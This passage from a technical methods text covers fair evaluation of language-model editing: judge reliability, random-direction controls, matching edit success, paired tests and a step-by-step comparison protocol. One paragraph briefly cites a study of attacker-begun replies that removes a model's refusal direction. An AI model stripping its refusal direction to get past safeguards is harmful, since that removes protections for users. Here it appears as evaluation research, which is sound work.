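The CrispEdit results come from this stricter procedure. Ikram and colleagues let the model generate up to 40 tokens, stopping earlier if it produces a full stop, a line break or an end marker. Their judging model marks contradictions and repeated answers as wrong.

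The answer key still needs checking. One edit's target is "mezzo-srano", a misspelling of the voice type "mezzo-soprano". The model edited with AlphaEdit wrote the correct spelling, while the one edited with CrispEdit reproduced the error. A judge that follows the key too literally would score the misspelling higher.

Models used as judges also make mistakes. Aamir and Bin Adil's judge agreed with a human on 81% of 200 replies. In Jalal-Kamali's *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), repeating the same judging prompt reproduced 96.3% of the labels, but removing a note about what each item tested lowered the share to 86.6%. The judge should therefore not be told the study's hypothesis or which model wrote the answer.

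*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also criticizes the test questions, which rarely include cases where the new answer would be wrong. Suppose an edit makes a model say "Glasgow" whenever Gazi University appears. The model would pass the standard questions about the university's headquarters, but it would also say "Glasgow" when asked where the headquarters are not. The paper tests for such shortcuts with negated questions and fact-checking, and concludes that even leading methods often rely on them.

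### Random controls

An edit can change a behaviour because it removes the right direction or because it disturbs the model. Removing a random direction for comparison helps separate these explanations. In two rounds of 50 prompts, Jalal-Kamali tested removing a direction linked to Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The direction was removed from the activations in every layer.

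| | First 50 prompts | Other 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, no removal | 21 | 23 |
| Clarifying questions, linked direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Clarifying questions, random direction removed | 19 | 23 |
| Completions altered by the random removal | 42 | 44 |

Removing a random direction changed most of the text but hardly affected the habit. This is good evidence that the linked direction matters, and it shows that changed wording is a poor sign of a targeted effect. For each round, Jalal-Kamali estimated the direction from the other half of the prompts. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky estimate.

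However, two directions of equal length don't produce equally large edits, because the activations may extend much further along a direction linked to a behaviour than along a random one. A weight edit allows a closer match. If the real edit is −αd(dᵀWM), the control can be

ΔW = −αr(dᵀWM)

where r is a random direction of length 1. The control changes the same columns, has the same norm and shifts the matrix's output by the same distance for every input, but along r instead of d.

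Comparing an edit with one random direction isn't enough. In a study of whether models recognise replies that an attacker has begun for them, Nguyen and colleagues compared removing the refusal direction with ten random removals. On four models, random removals produced part of the effect, and on Qwen3-14B they produced about as much as the refusal direction did. MMLU accuracy was nearly stable in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish a targeted edit from an arbitrary one. Even with ten random edits, an edit that is no better than random has a 1/11 chance, or 9%, of beating them all. With 19, the chance is 5%.

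The control also needs enough data. Aamir and Bin Adil found that removing a well-validated direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced wrong changes by 4.8 points. Removing a poorly validated one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced them by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. They treat the smaller result as no effect, but its interval includes the 4.8-point reduction found in the 7B model.

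A useful control for a row-level edit is to edit a random set of neurons instead, which tests whether the choice of neurons matters. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the original ones and have similar average activations, because editing rarely active neurons would make the control look harmless. The control update should also have the same norm as the real one.

### Comparing edits that succeed equally often

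Retention results for different editing methods are comparable only when the methods have similar edit success. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GRACE had 100% locality after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, but only 2.2% of the edits worked when the model wrote its own answers.

Comparing the losses from two edits can mislead when their success rates differ. Suppose a whole-matrix edit succeeds 98% of the time and loses 60 other answers, while a row-level edit succeeds 85% of the time and loses 30. If weakening the whole-matrix edit to 85% success reduces its losses to 25, it is the better method at that level, even though it lost more answers at 98%. Evaluators should therefore run each method at several strengths and compare losses where success is equal, both on the original wording and on rewordings.

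A study that compares two editing methods should also test the edited models directly against each other. Suppose the whole-matrix edit loses 30 answers that the original model got right and gains 15 that it got wrong, while the row-level edit loses 25 and gains 15. The one-sided p-values are about 0.02 and 0.08, so only the whole-matrix edit shows significant harm at the 0.05 level. Yet the two edited models' scores differ by only five answers. A paired test of whether one method preserves more has to use the questions that one edited model gets right and the other gets wrong.

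Even then, a paired test on questions compares only two particular models. Editing a different set of facts, or the same facts in another order, could give a different result. Gupta and colleagues found that ROME collapsed at very different points on four random sets of facts. Repeated editing runs are therefore needed, however many questions the test includes.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

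The following protocol compares a whole-matrix edit with a row-level edit on the same model.

1. Use the same layers, training prompts and objective for both edits. To remove a behaviour, estimate the direction once and apply it to all columns or only the selected ones. To change a fact, choose the neurons first and solve for an update restricted to their columns, because masking a finished update can undo its protection of other facts.
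2. Choose the strength of each edit on a separate set of facts or prompts, so that both succeed equally often with free answers and on rewordings. Then check the match on new ones. With 1,000 new edits and 90% success, the margin on each success rate is 1.9 points. Fix the settings and the list of tests before looking at the retention results.
3. Run the unedited model twice with the same precision and software as the edited ones. The flips between these two runs show how many changes to expect without an edit. Add at least 19 random sets of neurons of matched size and activity, and 19 random directions if the edit removes a direction.
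4. Test other facts about the edited subject, facts about similar subjects, and rare facts from unrelated fields. Add a broad exam, problems that require several written steps, and instruction-following. For fact edits, include negated questions. Measure total variation on ordinary text that played no part in calculating the edit.
5. Let the model write and end its own answers wherever possible. Have a person check a sample of the judge's decisions, and count wrong answers, refusals and unreadable text separately.
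6. Use about 6,200 questions for any test that should detect or rule out a one-point difference when 10% of answers differ between the models. If only 1,500 are available, claim only to detect differences of two points.
7. Repeat the comparison on at least five random sets of edits, and report every run. When several test questions belong to one edit, calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole edits, because those questions aren't independent.
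8. For each subject, report the number of questions, the answers lost and gained by each edit, and the number of questions that only one of the two edited models got right. Correct for multiple tests, since about three of MMLU's 57 subjects would show a significant loss at the 5% level by chance. With the strictest common correction, which divides 5% by 57, a subject with no gains needs at least 11 losses to count as significant. In a subject with only 100 questions, even a fall of ten points can therefore miss the threshold, so name in advance the subjects closest to the edited facts and give those more questions.
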